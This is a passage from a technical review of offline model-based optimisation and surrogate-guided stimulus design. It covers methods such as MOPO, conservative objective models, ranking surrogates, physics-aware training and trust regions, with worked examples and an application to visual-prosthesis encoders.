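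*f*(*c*) ≥ *f̂*(*c*) − λ*u*(*c*) ≥ *f̂*(*s*) − λ*u*(*s*) ≥ *f*(*s*) − 2λ*u*(*s*)

The outer inequalities follow from the assumption about the error, and the middle one from the choice of *c*. The chosen stimulus is therefore almost as good as any stimulus for which the surrogate's uncertainty is close to zero, but it may be much worse than one for which the uncertainty is high.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recordings. The method fits a world model to the recordings and subtracts λ*u* from the reward for each action. The paper proves that the total penalised reward in the world model never exceeds the true total, provided that *u* is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action. One version of the proof needs a large λ, because an error at one step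 can affect all later rewards. If rewards are at most 1 and each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, λ is 99.

In practice, the method does not meet these conditions. Nobody can compute a *u* that is certain to cover the error, so Yu and colleagues used the standard deviation that the world model predicts for each outcome, and the guarantee does not carry over. They chose λ from two values, 1 and 5, which are not directly comparable with the λ in the proof because this measure of uncertainty has different units. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later found that the best values could differ greatly from those in the original study.

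Later versions often measure uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately. *MOBODY* (2025), for example, trains seven world models, calculates the standard deviation of their predictions for each part of the next state, and uses the largest. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this disagreement reflects a lack of data, not randomness in the environment. In the comparison of design choices, ensemble measures tracked the world model's true errors most closely.

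#### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Like a second surrogate used as a referee, an ensemble misses errors that its members share. Take the earlier example in which the true score is *f*(*s*) = *s* − *s*²/4, the data cover only *s* = 0 to 1, and the device allows *s* up to 4. Suppose that three surrogates have learned these lines:

- *f̂*₁(*s*) = 0.73*s* + 0.050
- *f̂*₂(*s*) = 0.75*s* + 0.042
- *f̂*₃(*s*) = 0.77*s* + 0.034

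All three are within 0.06 of the true score across the data. At *s* = 4 they predict 2.97, 3.04 and 3.11, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The true score there is 0, so the average prediction is wrong by about fifty standard deviations.

No value of λ makes the search stop near the true peak at *s* = 2. The average prediction rises by 0.75 for each unit of *s*, while the standard deviation beyond the data rises by only 0.016, so the search still goes to *s* = 4 with any λ below about 46. With a larger λ, it ends at *s* = 0.4, where the lines cross and the disagreement is zero. The true score there is 0.36, less than half the 0.75 of the best stimulus in the data.

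Neural networks are more flexible than straight lines, and their predictions usually differ more from one another as inputs get further from the training data, but the networks can still share errors.

### Lowering predictions where the optimiser goes

Instead of estimating uncertainty, an engineer can train the surrogate to give low scores to the points that an optimiser would reach. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, do this as follows:

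1. Take a training stimulus *s*₀ with a measured score *y*.
2. Starting from *s*₀, climb the current surrogate for 50 gradient steps to an endpoint *s*ₜ.
3. Adjust the surrogate's weights to lower its prediction at *s*ₜ, raise its prediction at *s*₀, and fit the score *y*.
4. Repeat with other training stimuli.
5. When training ends, climb the finished surrogate from the best training stimulus, again for 50 steps.

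The surrogate minimises

α(average of *f̂*(*s*ₜ) − average of *f̂*(*s*₀)) + ½ × average of (*f̂*(*s*₀) − *y*)²

The term that raises predictions on the data keeps training from lowering the surrogate's predictions everywhere. Running the final search for the same number of steps as in training keeps it within the region where training has lowered the predictions.

#### One update by hand

In this example, the surrogate is the line *f̂*(*s*) = *ws* + *b*, with *w* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.042. The optimiser starts from *s*₀ = 1, where the measured score is 0.75, and takes 10 gradient steps with a step size of 0.4. Each step moves the stimulus by 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, so the endpoint is *s*ₜ = 4. The surrogate predicts 0.792 at the start and 3.042 at the endpoint.

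With α = 0.5 and the endpoint held fixed, the slopes of the loss are

- for *w*: 0.5 × (4 − 1) + (0.792 − 0.75) × 1 = 1.542
- for *b*: 0.5 × (1 − 1) + (0.792 − 0.75) = 0.042

A training step of 0.1 changes *w* to 0.596 and *b* to 0.038. The prediction falls from 3.04 to 2.42 at the endpoint and from 0.79 to 0.63 at the start. The prediction at the start is now below the measured 0.75, so the squared error will push it up in the next update.

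Over many updates on the whole dataset, the two forces balance. The conservative term pulls the slope down with a strength of 4α*w*, and the squared error pulls it back up with a strength of (0.75 − *w*)/12. They are equal when *w* = 0.75/(1 + 48α). A final search from *s* = 1 then gives:

| α | Slope *w* | Endpoint | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 4.00 | 3.04 | 0.00 |
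| 0.01 | 0.51 | 3.03 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.042 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 1.28 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.06 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

With a small α the surrogate still overestimates scores, while a large α barely lets the search leave the data. The best value here is about 0.042, but an engineer could not know that without the true scores. Trabucco and colleagues make the choice easier by limiting how far the average prediction at the endpoints may exceed the average prediction on the data, and training adjusts α to stay within that limit. After they put all scores on a common scale, a limit of 0.5 worked for every task with continuous settings and 2.0 for every task with discrete ones.

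They also prove that, under several assumptions, the surrogate does not overestimate scores close to the data. The method resembles adversarial training because the surrogate learns from points that an optimiser reached by maximising the surrogate's own predictions. Unlike alternating retraining, the method has no true scores for those points, so it lowers their predicted scores even when their true scores are high.

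### Searching only among plausible stimuli

A prior is an assumption, made before the search begins, about which stimuli are plausible. One way to impose it is to restrict the optimiser to the outputs of a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic examples.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used this method to find images that strongly excite one unit of an image-recognition network. Searching over pixels tends to produce unrecognisable patterns. They therefore used a generator *G*, which turns a list of numbers *y*, called a code, into an image. With *h* for the unit's response, they searched for the code that maximises

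*h*(*G*(*y*)) − λ‖*y*‖

with λ = 0.005. They also kept each number in the code within a range based on its values for real photographs. Backpropagation runs from the unit through the image to the code, and only the code changes.

The images looked almost real, and they remained convincing when the target was a network of the same design trained to recognise places instead of objects. Image quality declined for GoogLeNet and ResNet, which have different designs. These comparisons tested the generator and do not show whether an image made for one network would also excite another. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image excited its unit and how recognisable it was.

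Many newer generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until an image appears. To guide the process towards a target, the computer adds the surrogate's slope to each step, which moves the image *x* roughly in the direction

∇log *p*(*x*) + *w*∇*f̂*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) describes how common images like *x* are in the generator's training data, and *w* sets the strength of the guidance. In neuroscience, *f̂* predicts the response of a neuron or brain region. If *w* is too large, following the surrogate's gradient can still make the image unrealistic.

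A generator also doesn't guarantee that a stimulus will work as well on a brain as on the model. In the amygdala experiment described earlier, images made with a generator did no better than the best photographs.

#### When a prior helps

A generator stops the optimiser from exploiting surrogate errors that it can reach only through implausible stimuli. Suppose a generator turns 20 numbers into a stimulus with 675 settings, and the gradient of the surrogate's error is three times as long as the true system's gradient and perpendicular to it. Without the generator, only a tenth of the predicted gain from a small step along the surrogate's gradient is real. If the error's gradient points in a random direction, about 20/675 of its squared length lies in directions that the generator allows. If the true gradient lies entirely in those directions, the real share of the gain rises to 1/(1 + 9 ×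 20/675), or 79 per cent.

But if the generator's directions are unrelated to the true response, it reduces both slopes by the same proportion and the real share stays at a tenth. The prior therefore has to describe stimuli that matter to the true system. Photographs are a reasonable choice for the visual system, but there is no comparable collection of good stimuli for implants that a generator could learn from.

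*ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) creates such a collection artificially for general design problems. It fits many smooth functions to the data, finds designs that score low and high on each function, and trains a network to turn low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones. It then applies the network to the best real designs. The method assumes that the fitted functions resemble the true one, and if they all share an error, the network will learn it.

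Qian and colleagues use a diffusion model that generates a sequence of designs instead of a single one. They link training designs into paths from low to high scores, preferring neighbours that lie in the direction of an ensemble's gradient. After training on these paths, the model generates new ones with a target score of 1.3 or 1.5 times the best in the data.

### Cutting selected gradients

A surrogate's gradients are sometimes reliable for one kind of input but not for another, so an engineer can block the unreliable ones. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, February 2026) does this in a planner called GRASP.

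An ordinary gradient planner feeds the world model's prediction for one step into the next, which is slow and hard to optimise over many steps. GRASP instead starts with a guess for every intermediate state and adjusts the states and actions together until each state follows from the one before. This gives the optimiser a new way to exploit the world model, because a tiny change to a state's numerical description can make the model predict almost anything. Psenka and colleagues show that slightly adjusting a state far from the goal can make the model predict that doing nothing will reach the goal in one step.

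GRASP therefore treats each state as a constant when it enters the world model. Let *z*ₜ be the state at step *t*, *a*ₜ the action and *z*\* the goal, with a bar marking a value through which no gradient passes. The planner minimises

Σ ‖*f̂*(*z̄*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + β Σ ‖*f̂*(*z̄*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *z*\*‖²

The first sum makes each state match the model's prediction from the state before, and the second pulls every predicted state towards the goal. Because of the bars, the optimiser can improve a prediction only by changing the action, not the state the prediction is based on. The planner also adds random noise to the states to avoid getting stuck on routes that run straight through a wall.

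Psenka and colleagues prove that a differentiable loss that blocks the model's gradients with respect to the states cannot guarantee that its minima are plans that are possible under the model. After every 100 steps, GRASP therefore runs 25 steps of ordinary gradient descent through the whole sequence.

On PushT, the block-pushing task, with goals 40 steps away, GRASP succeeded in 59.0 per cent of attempts with the gradients cut and 46.6 per cent with them left intact. Without the periodic ordinary steps, it succeeded in only 1.6 per cent. Sampling-based search succeeded slightly more often (61.4 per cent), but its successful attempts took about four times as long. With goals 80 steps away, GRASP succeeded in 10.4 per cent of attempts, ordinary gradient planning in 6.4 per cent and sampling in 2.8 per cent.

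All these figures measure success inside the learned world model. A plan that depended on impossible intermediate states fails when the model runs its actions from the start, but a plan that exploits the model's other errors still counts as a success. The experiment therefore shows that cutting the gradients helps the planner search the model, but it doesn't show that the plans work better in the true system.

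An implant encoder has no separate state input to protect. The closest equivalent is to fix a setting whose effects the surrogate predicts badly, as Granley and colleagues did with pulse duration. This removes one source of error, but the optimiser can no longer adjust that setting to improve the stimulus.

### Learning the order instead of the score

An optimiser needs the surrogate to rank stimuli correctly, not to predict their exact scores. Suppose three stimuli have true scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. A surrogate that predicts 0.2, 0.86 and 0.84 has a mean squared error of 0.0024 but ranks the second stimulus above the third. A surrogate that predicts 5, 6 and 7 ranks all three correctly, even though its mean squared error is about 29.

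Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train a surrogate on pairs of designs. For a better design *s*₁ and a worse one *s*₂, the loss is

max(0, 0.4 − (*f̂*(*s*₁) − *f̂*(*s*₂)))

The loss is zero when the model scores the better design at least 0.4 above the other, so such pairs don't affect training. In most pairs, one design comes from a high-scoring group and the other from the rest of the data. In a tenth of all pairs, both come from the high-scoring group. This focuses training on recognising the best designs. Afterwards, the researchers rescale the predictions to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because a ranking loss does not fix their scale, and the size of the gradient steps depends on that scale.

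#### What the theory proves

Lyu and colleagues define the ranking error as the probability that the surrogate fails to rate a random near-optimal design above a random design from the rest. They prove an upper limit on this error for each kind of training. With *C* and *C*′ standing for terms that depend on the surrogate's flexibility and the amount of data, the limits are

- trained on pairs: ranking error on the training pairs + *C* + Δ
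- trained on squared error: (8/γ²) × (squared error on the training data + *C*′)

Δ measures how much the training pairs differ from the pairs that matter, and γ is the smallest difference in true score between a near-optimal design and one that is not near-optimal. If γ is 0.1, the squared error is multiplied by 800. A squared training error of 0.002 then gives a limit of at least 1.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

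Lyu and colleagues conclude that ranking provably outperforms squared error when γ is small, the distribution shift is moderate and the surrogate ranks its training data well. Their proof does not establish this, because it compares only upper limits on the error, and the higher limit may be loose. The comparison is also uneven. Only the limit for ranking includes a term for distribution shift, because the proof for squared error treats the training designs as if they came from the same mixture of near-optimal and other designs used to measure the ranking error.

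Ranking losses also don't stop the optimiser from leaving the training data. In the straight-line example, the true score rises steadily between *s* = 0 and 1, so the line ranks every pair of training stimuli correctly, but it still scores *s* = 4 highest.

Keeping the ranking error small may not be enough for gradient search either. The surrogate with ripples from the earlier example misranks only stimuli with nearly equal scores, but the search still gets stuck on a false peak. Gradient search needs accurate slopes along its path. For convex losses, Qian and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's slope along the path is never wrong by more than ζ, and the permitted region is *D* across, gradient descent on the surrogate gets within about ζ*D* of the lowest true loss, given enough steps.

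In another result, Lyu and colleagues replace Δ with terms that include the average distance from the near-optimal designs to the data, so the limit on the error grows as good designs lie further from the data. Because this is only an upper limit, it does not prove that a surrogate must fail on distant designs. However, the impossibility results that Qian and colleagues review show that for some problems, every method that uses only random samples fails.

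Lyu and colleagues also tested the idea on the Branin function, a standard test problem with two inputs and three peaks. They trained surrogates on the worst 60 per cent of the sampled points. The surrogate trained on squared error flattened the landscape and missed at least one peak, while their ranking surrogate recovered all three. The ranking surrogate also had the lowest ranking error at every distance from the data, but every surrogate's error grew with distance.

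### What the design benchmarks show

Most of these methods have results on Design-Bench, a collection of design problems. Each method receives a fixed set of designs with their scores and proposes 128 new designs. The benchmark evaluates all 128 and reports the best score. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst design in a larger, partly hidden dataset and 1 to the best, so a new design can score above 1.

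The source of the "true" score differs between tasks. For Ant and D'Kitty, which involve the body shapes of two walking robots, it comes from a physics simulator. In TF-Bind-8, the goal is to find an eight-letter DNA sequence that a protein binds strongly. The score comes from experiments, which could cover all 65,536 possible sequences. TF-Bind-10 is the same problem with ten letters. The superconductor task involves scoring materials that nobody has made, so its "true" score is the prediction of another learned model, called an oracle.

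Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods, with these average results over eight runs:

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF-Bind-8 | TF-Bind-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the data | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 |
| Gradient search, one surrogate | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| Gradient search, ensemble average | 0.306 | 0.875 | 0.508 | 0.985 | 0.633 |
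| Gradient search, lowest prediction in the ensemble | 0.282 | 0.884 | 0.514 | 0.979 | 0.632 |
| Conservative objective model | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 |
| Ranking surrogate | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.655 |
| ROOT | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.451 | 0.977 | 0.653 |
| Diffusion over paths | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 |

On Ant, gradient search through one surrogate produced robots that scored less than half as high as the best robot in the data. Averaging an ensemble's predictions or using the lowest one barely helped, as would happen if the ensemble's members shared the same errors. Neither method subtracts a multiple of the members' disagreement, so these results don't test that penalty directly. The conservative and ranking surrogates, ROOT and the diffusion method all scored above 0.9.

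Plain gradient search did well on the other three tasks outside robotics. The ranking surrogate scored within 0.01 of it on all three, and the conservative model scored lower than it on superconductors. Caution therefore helped most on tasks where unrestricted search failed, and could lower the score on others.

The superconductor result is hard to interpret because the surrogate and the oracle may have learned some of the same errors. A search that exploits those errors will receive a high "true" score. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether plain gradient search scored higher because it found better materials or because it exploited shared errors.

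Across five tasks, the ranking surrogate had an average rank of 4.8, the second best of 25 methods, behind the diffusion method (3.1). In a separate comparison, Lyu and colleagues' version came first, but its average scores were within one standard deviation of the earlier ranking method's on every task. The evidence that ranking works well is therefore stronger than the evidence for their way of choosing pairs.

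Reporting the best score among 128 designs suits a laboratory that can test all 128, since the result is the same even if the other 127 are useless. Qian and colleagues take advantage of this by dividing their candidates into 128 groups and choosing the one with the highest prediction from each, which improved the average score on all five tasks. An implant delivers one stimulus per camera frame and cannot discard bad ones, so the score of a typical design would be a better guide than the best score.

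### The cost of staying near the data

The highest average score for Ant, 1.712, came from CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that compares predicted scores without using slopes and does nothing to stay near the data. That was far above the best design in the full dataset and every cautious method. However, its scores varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.754), and on D'Kitty it averaged only 0.725, well below the best design in the data. Excellent designs can therefore lie far from the data, but an engineer who cannot test them has no reliable way to tell them from failures.

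Too much caution can even prevent a method from performing as well as the best behaviour in its data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance when the recordings include expert behaviour. In theory, accurate uncertainty estimates and a well-chosen λ should prevent this, but both are hard to get without testing on the true system.

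Keeping the optimiser close to the training stimuli could be especially limiting for implants. Granley and colleagues fitted their surrogate to stimuli with randomly chosen electrodes and settings, but drawing a digit requires coordinating many electrodes. A search that stayed close to those stimuli would mostly produce random scatters of light.

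## What changes when the true system is part of the training loop?

If the true system supplies the response at every training step, errors in the surrogate cannot make a bad stimulus score well. The surrogate only provides the direction in which to change the stimulus, so its errors can slow the search or stop it too early. This method requires running the true system hundreds or thousands of times, which is easy with a laser and a camera but hard with a patient.

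### Physics-aware training

Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, developed the method for machines that compute with physical processes. In one of these machines, a laser pulse passes through a crystal that changes its colours. Part of the pulse's spectrum carries the data, and the rest holds adjustable settings. Each training step goes as follows:

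1. Send the data and the current settings into the device.
2. Measure the output.
3. Subtract the desired output from the measured one to get the error.
4. Pass this error back through a digital model of the device to estimate how the loss changes with each setting.
5. Move every setting a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat.

The digital model is the surrogate. In the notation used for implants, and with half the squared error as the loss, the update is

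*s* ← *s* − η *Ĵ*ᵀ(*f*(*s*) − *t*)

where *Ĵ* is the table of the surrogate's slopes, one for each pair of a setting and a part of the response. Ordinary end-to-end training has *f̂*(*s*) in place of *f*(*s*), so both the error and the slopes come from the surrogate. Alternating retraining makes *f̂*(*s*) more accurate, but the encoder still learns from predictions.

Wright and colleagues trained the laser device to recognise seven spoken vowels. The data went through the crystal five times, with new settings each time. The surrogate's typical error was only 1 to 2 per cent for each output value. But when the team trained the settings on the surrogate alone and then loaded them into the device, it identified at most about 40 per cent of the vowels, even though the team had improved this method's results by adding an accurate model of the device's noise. With physics-aware training, the device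 identified 93 per cent. The difference is far too large to be chance, even with only 49 recordings in the test set.

Physics-aware training helps partly because it measures the output of every stage, which avoids a build-up of model error from one stage to the next. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021 preprint) gives the example of a true function 2*x*^1.1 modelled as 2.01*x*^1.1. The model is wrong by 0.5 per cent after one application, 3 per cent after five and about 30 per cent after twenty. An implant has only one physical stage, so it would gain less from this. But the preprint treats the build-up of errors over thousands of training steps as the bigger problem.

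Less accurate surrogates were also good enough. An electronic circuit reached 93 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, although its surrogate was off by 5 to 10 per cent on each output value. A simulated network of oscillators reached 99.1 per cent despite a mismatch of more than 20 per cent between it and its surrogate.

### When the surrogate's slope is wrong

Suppose a device with one setting responds with *f*(*s*) = 2*s*, the surrogate predicts *f̂*(*s*) = *s* + 0.6, and the target response is 1. Both searches below start at *s* = 0 with a step size of 0.2.

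| Step | Surrogate only: predicted response | Surrogate only: true response | Device in the loop: measured response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The surrogate-only search settles at *s* = 0.4, where the predicted response matches the target exactly but the true response is 0.8. The search with the device in the loop reaches the target, but its surrogate has half the correct slope, so each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining error instead of 80 per cent.

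If the surrogate's slope were −1, the error would grow by 40 per cent at every step, so the search would fail, but the measurements would show this at once. A slope of 6 would also make the error grow, because each step would overshoot the target. A smaller step size would fix the overshooting but would not correct the wrong sign of the −1 slope.

Wright and colleagues explain that when there are many settings, the surrogate's gradient is good enough in principle if its dot product with the true gradient is positive, meaning the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. An error perpendicular to the true gradient never breaks this condition, however large it is. As the earlier calculation showed, such an error inflates the predicted gain, but the step still helps. With the true system in the loop, the score excludes this false part of the gain.

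A wrong slope can also make the search stop in the wrong place when no stimulus matches the target exactly, as is often the case with implants. Suppose one setting, *s*, brightens two pixels equally, and the target has the first pixel at 1 and the second at 0. The best compromise is *s* = 0.5, with a total squared error of 0.50. If the surrogate has only half the correct slope for the second pixel, the search stops at *s* = 0.67, with an error of 0.56. The measured error is correct, but it doesn't show that a better stimulus exists.

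In a simulated version of the vowel experiment, the team could calculate the true gradient. Training on the surrogate alone stopped helping after about 350 passes through the data. Physics-aware training kept pace with training on the true gradient for about 500 passes, then slowed, and reached about 96 per cent accuracy. Its results fluctuated after about 2,000 passes. Wright and colleagues suspect that small errors in the estimated gradient made the settings drift once they were close to the best ones.

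### Cameras in the loop

A holographic display forms an image by making light waves interfere. A panel delays laser light by a different amount at each pixel, and the engineer has to find the delays that produce the desired picture. The usual optical model leaves out flaws in the real equipment. For example, up to a fifth of the light may leave the panel unmodified.

In *Neural Holography*, Peng, Choi and colleagues (2020) corrected for such flaws by photographing the displayed image and adjusting the hologram to reduce the difference from the target. In *Michelson Holography*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2020) give the update rule, which takes the error from the measured image and the slopes from the idealised model, as in physics-aware training. They measured contrast as the difference between the brightest and darkest parts of a test pattern, divided by the brightness of the darkest. With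 one panel, camera feedback raised contrast from 15.5 to 28.4 in green light and from 27.3 to 33.4 in red, but only from 8.75 to 9.51 in blue, where the panel controls the light less well. Adding a second panel raised the blue figure to 20.9, so the display had been the main limit on blue contrast.

Each image took about 500 rounds and 500 seconds, far too long for a headset. Chakravarthula, Tseng and colleagues (2020), in *Learned Hardware-in-the-loop Phase Retrieval for Holographic Near-Eye Displays*, therefore trained a network on captured images to learn how light actually travels through the display. Peng and colleagues also used the camera to train a network that computes holograms in real time. Their approach is closest to an implant encoder, because the true system is used in training but the finished network works without feedback.

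Newer work either retrains the surrogate on measurements from the true system or does without a surrogate. *Impact of aberrations in SLM-based far-field holography* (2026) describes alternating retraining on a physical device, where the surrogate is used to compute holograms and then learns from camera recordings of them. Each layer of such a surrogate can represent a known optical flaw, and researchers often add a small general-purpose network for the remaining flaws. Without a surrogate, *Model-free Optical Processors using In Situ Reinforcement Learning with Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) trains an optical processor by trial and error on the device itself, and *Gradient descent in materia through homodyne gradient extraction* obtains the gradients from the physical material.

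### Checking each step with a trust region

A trust region limits how far the optimiser may move before it checks the surrogate. The optimiser finds the stimulus with the best predicted score within a distance Δ of the current one, runs it on the true system, and calculates

ratio = measured improvement / predicted improvement

A ratio near 1 means the surrogate is reliable over this distance, so Δ can stay the same or grow. If the ratio is low, the optimiser shrinks Δ. If the measured score got worse, the optimiser also returns to the previous stimulus.

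The earlier straight-line surrogate predicts a gain of 0.75 for each unit of *s*, while the true score is *s* − *s*²/4. The search starts at *s* = 0.4 with Δ = 1 and halves Δ whenever the ratio is below 0.25.

| From | To | Predicted gain | Measured gain | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.73 | Accept |
| 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Accept, halve Δ |
| 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.38 | −0.16 | −0.43 | Reject, halve Δ |
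| 2.4 | 2.65 | 0.19 | −0.07 | −0.35 | Reject, halve Δ |

With the check, the search stops at *s* = 2.4 with a true score of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, instead of ending at *s* = 4 with a score of 0. It cannot get closer because the true score falls as *s* increases from 2.4 while the surrogate still predicts a rise, and reducing Δ does not change this. Trust-region methods therefore normally refit the surrogate around the current point. A line fitted to a few measurements near 2.4 would slope downwards and lead the search back towards the peak at 2.

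Measurement noise makes the ratio unreliable for small steps. If each measurement has a random error of 0.05, the difference between two has an error of about 0.07, so one comparison is not enough to confirm a gain of 0.02. Reducing the error of the difference to 0.01 takes 50 measurements at each point.

### Refitting the surrogate around the current point

Shirobokov, Kagan and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Optimization with Local Generative Surrogates*, refit the surrogate at every step:

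1. Choose a set of points close to the current settings.
2. Run the simulator at each of them.
3. Train a surrogate on these results and on any earlier ones from the same neighbourhood.
4. Use its slope to take one step, then start again from the new settings.

The surrogate only has to be accurate in a small region that moves with the search. Shirobokov and colleagues call their method "trust-region like", but it takes every step without comparing the actual improvement to the predicted one, and it keeps the region the same size. If the region is too large or too small, the search may diverge.

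One test of the method was to design a magnet that keeps unwanted particles called muons away from a detector, by adjusting 42 parameters that set the magnet's shape. Earlier work had used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the results so far and uses its predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next trial. With a similar number of simulator runs, about 5,000, local surrogates found a design whose loss was about 25 per cent lower and whose magnet was shorter and lighter.

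Like nudging each setting in turn, the method generally needs about one run per setting at each step, but it needs fewer when the response depends on only a few combinations of settings. On a test problem with 100 settings but only ten combinations that mattered, it beat all the other methods. On an ordinary problem with ten settings it was about as fast as nudging, and on one with two settings Bayesian optimisation was faster. The comparisons did not include a surrogate fitted once in advance, so they do not show how much exploitation the refitting prevented.

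### Experiments on living retinas

An experiment by Haji Ghaffari and colleagues on retinas from ten mice gives an idea of how long such loops take on tissue. Each 10-second trial recorded the cells for five seconds before the pulses and five seconds during them. Including the time to fit and search the networks, 20 trials took about four and a half minutes, and all 46 possible settings took nine. At four and a half minutes per electrode, a 60-electrode implant would take four and a half hours to cover only two settings per electrode and no combinations of electrodes.

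On average, the search found the best achievable type of response with a batch of ten trials. The best type was a small, round patch of active cells in seven of the 24 regions and a small, elongated one in the other 17. These trial counts understate how many trials the method used, because the team drew a fresh batch whenever a search failed and did not reuse the earlier results. A region that needed the batch of 20 had already gone through batches of 5, 10 and 15, for a total of 50 trials, more than the 46 needed to try everything. Reusing the earlier trials would avoid this excess.

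Shah, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation*, measured far more in advance. They placed isolated macaque and rat retinas on an array of 512 electrodes and tested each electrode at 40 currents, for a total of 20,480 stimuli. For every stimulus, they estimated how likely each recorded cell was to fire. A program then built up an image, reconstructed from the cells' activity, by repeatedly choosing the stimulus expected to bring it closest to the target.

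The program predicts the result of a sequence by adding up the responses to its separate stimuli. To make this more accurate, it avoids stimulating a cell again too soon and does not use nearby electrodes at the same moment. To check how far apart the electrodes have to be, the team tested 754 pairs of electrodes and seven cells from four macaque retinas. A second electrode 200 micrometres away changed the current needed to activate a cell by less than 5 per cent on average.

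Shah and colleagues tested complete sequences on rat retina, with 20 target images and 25 repeats of each. The reconstructions captured much of each image's structure and stopped improving after about 225 stimuli, or roughly 0.7 seconds at one every 3 milliseconds. But they were less accurate than the calibration had predicted. Shah and colleagues suggest that the tissue may have changed or moved during the experiment, or that stimuli in quick succession may have affected one another. So even a lookup table measured on the same retina can differ from how that retina actually responds. The program planned its sequences from average responses and did not correct them after each stimulus, so it could not compensate for such changes.

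### Tuning an encoder through a user's choices

A person cannot report the brightness of every pixel, which physics-aware training would need to calculate the error. But a person can say which of two images looks better. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses* uses such choices to adapt an encoder to a patient. The encoder takes a target image and 13 numbers that describe the patient, including the size and elongation of phosphenes and the position of the implant. Its weights stay fixed after training on a differentiable phosphene model, and the tuning searches only for the 13 numbers:

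1. Encode the same target with two different sets of numbers.
2. Let the user choose the better percept.
3. Update a statistical model of how much the user would like each possible set.
4. Compare the current favourite with the set for which the outcome is most uncertain, and repeat.

In simulation, the tuning worked even when the simulated patients chose at random in two out of three comparisons, and the final error was 0.07. With the 17 sighted students in the study by Schoinas and colleagues, the error after 60 comparisons was 0.27. The students may have cared about something other than pixel error, so the higher error does not necessarily mean the images looked worse to them.

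The students also tested encoders with wrong assumptions. When the assumed threshold currents were wrong by up to 300 per cent, all 17 students preferred the tuned encoder to the alternatives. When the simulated patients' 13 numbers fell outside the training range, 14 of the 17 still preferred it, but their preference over the simple pixel-by-pixel encoding was much weaker.

In each condition, the phosphenes came from the same kind of model that had trained the encoder. That model draws one oval blob for each electrode and adds the blobs together. If a real patient saw two separate spots from one electrode, or less light from two electrodes together than the sum predicts, no choice of the 13 numbers could describe that patient. That patient's choices would still favour the least bad encoder available, but every candidate would have learned from a model of the wrong form. If the encoder exploits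 an error that is present for all values of the 13 numbers, tuning them will not remove the error.

### Searching afresh for every image

The February 2026 method by Konermann and colleagues needs no trained encoder. For each new image *x*, it repeats the update

*s* ← clip(*s* − α*P*ᵀ(*Ps* − *x*))

where *P* holds the percept that each electrode produces alone, α is the step size that most reduces the linear model's error, and "clip" moves any setting outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. This is almost the same formula as in physics-aware training, except that the predicted response *Ps* takes the place of a measured one.

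The calculation is fast because each electrode usually affects only a small part of the image, so most entries of *P* are close to zero. On an ordinary graphics card, the method matched the image quality of good downsampling after 6.9 milliseconds for 225 electrodes and 147 milliseconds for 10,000, and it did better with more time. On pictures of clothing, it cut the mean absolute error by up to 81 per cent, from 0.070 to 0.013, for the simulated patient with small, round phosphenes and 10,000 electrodes. On photographs, the benefit for the two patients with ρ = 150 was marginal.

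Each search can still exploit errors in *P*. Konermann and colleagues note that the method depends on the assumed model of perception and that calibration with the user remains essential.

### What each method demands of the true system

| Method | True evaluations | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-aware training | One per example per step | Tends to average out over many steps |
| Camera in the loop | About 500 per image | Small if the camera is good |
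| Local surrogates | Up to about one per setting per step | Neighbourhood must be large enough for real differences to exceed the noise |
| Closed-loop search on mouse retina | Batches of 5 to 20 per region, 10 seconds each | Can distort small batches |
| Calibrated stimulation of 512 electrodes | 20,480 stimuli, with repeats | Repeats reduce it, but not slow changes in the tissue |
| Tuning by comparison | 60 comparisons of two percepts | Tolerates many random choices |
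| Search on a known model | None during the search | None during the search, but errors in the model remain |

Training a whole encoder on a living retina one measurement at a time looks impractical. The vowel task had 175 training examples, so a thousand passes would take 175,000 measurements. At 10 seconds each, that is about 20 days without a break. An implant that both stimulates and records could work much faster, but it would measure cell activity, not what the person sees.

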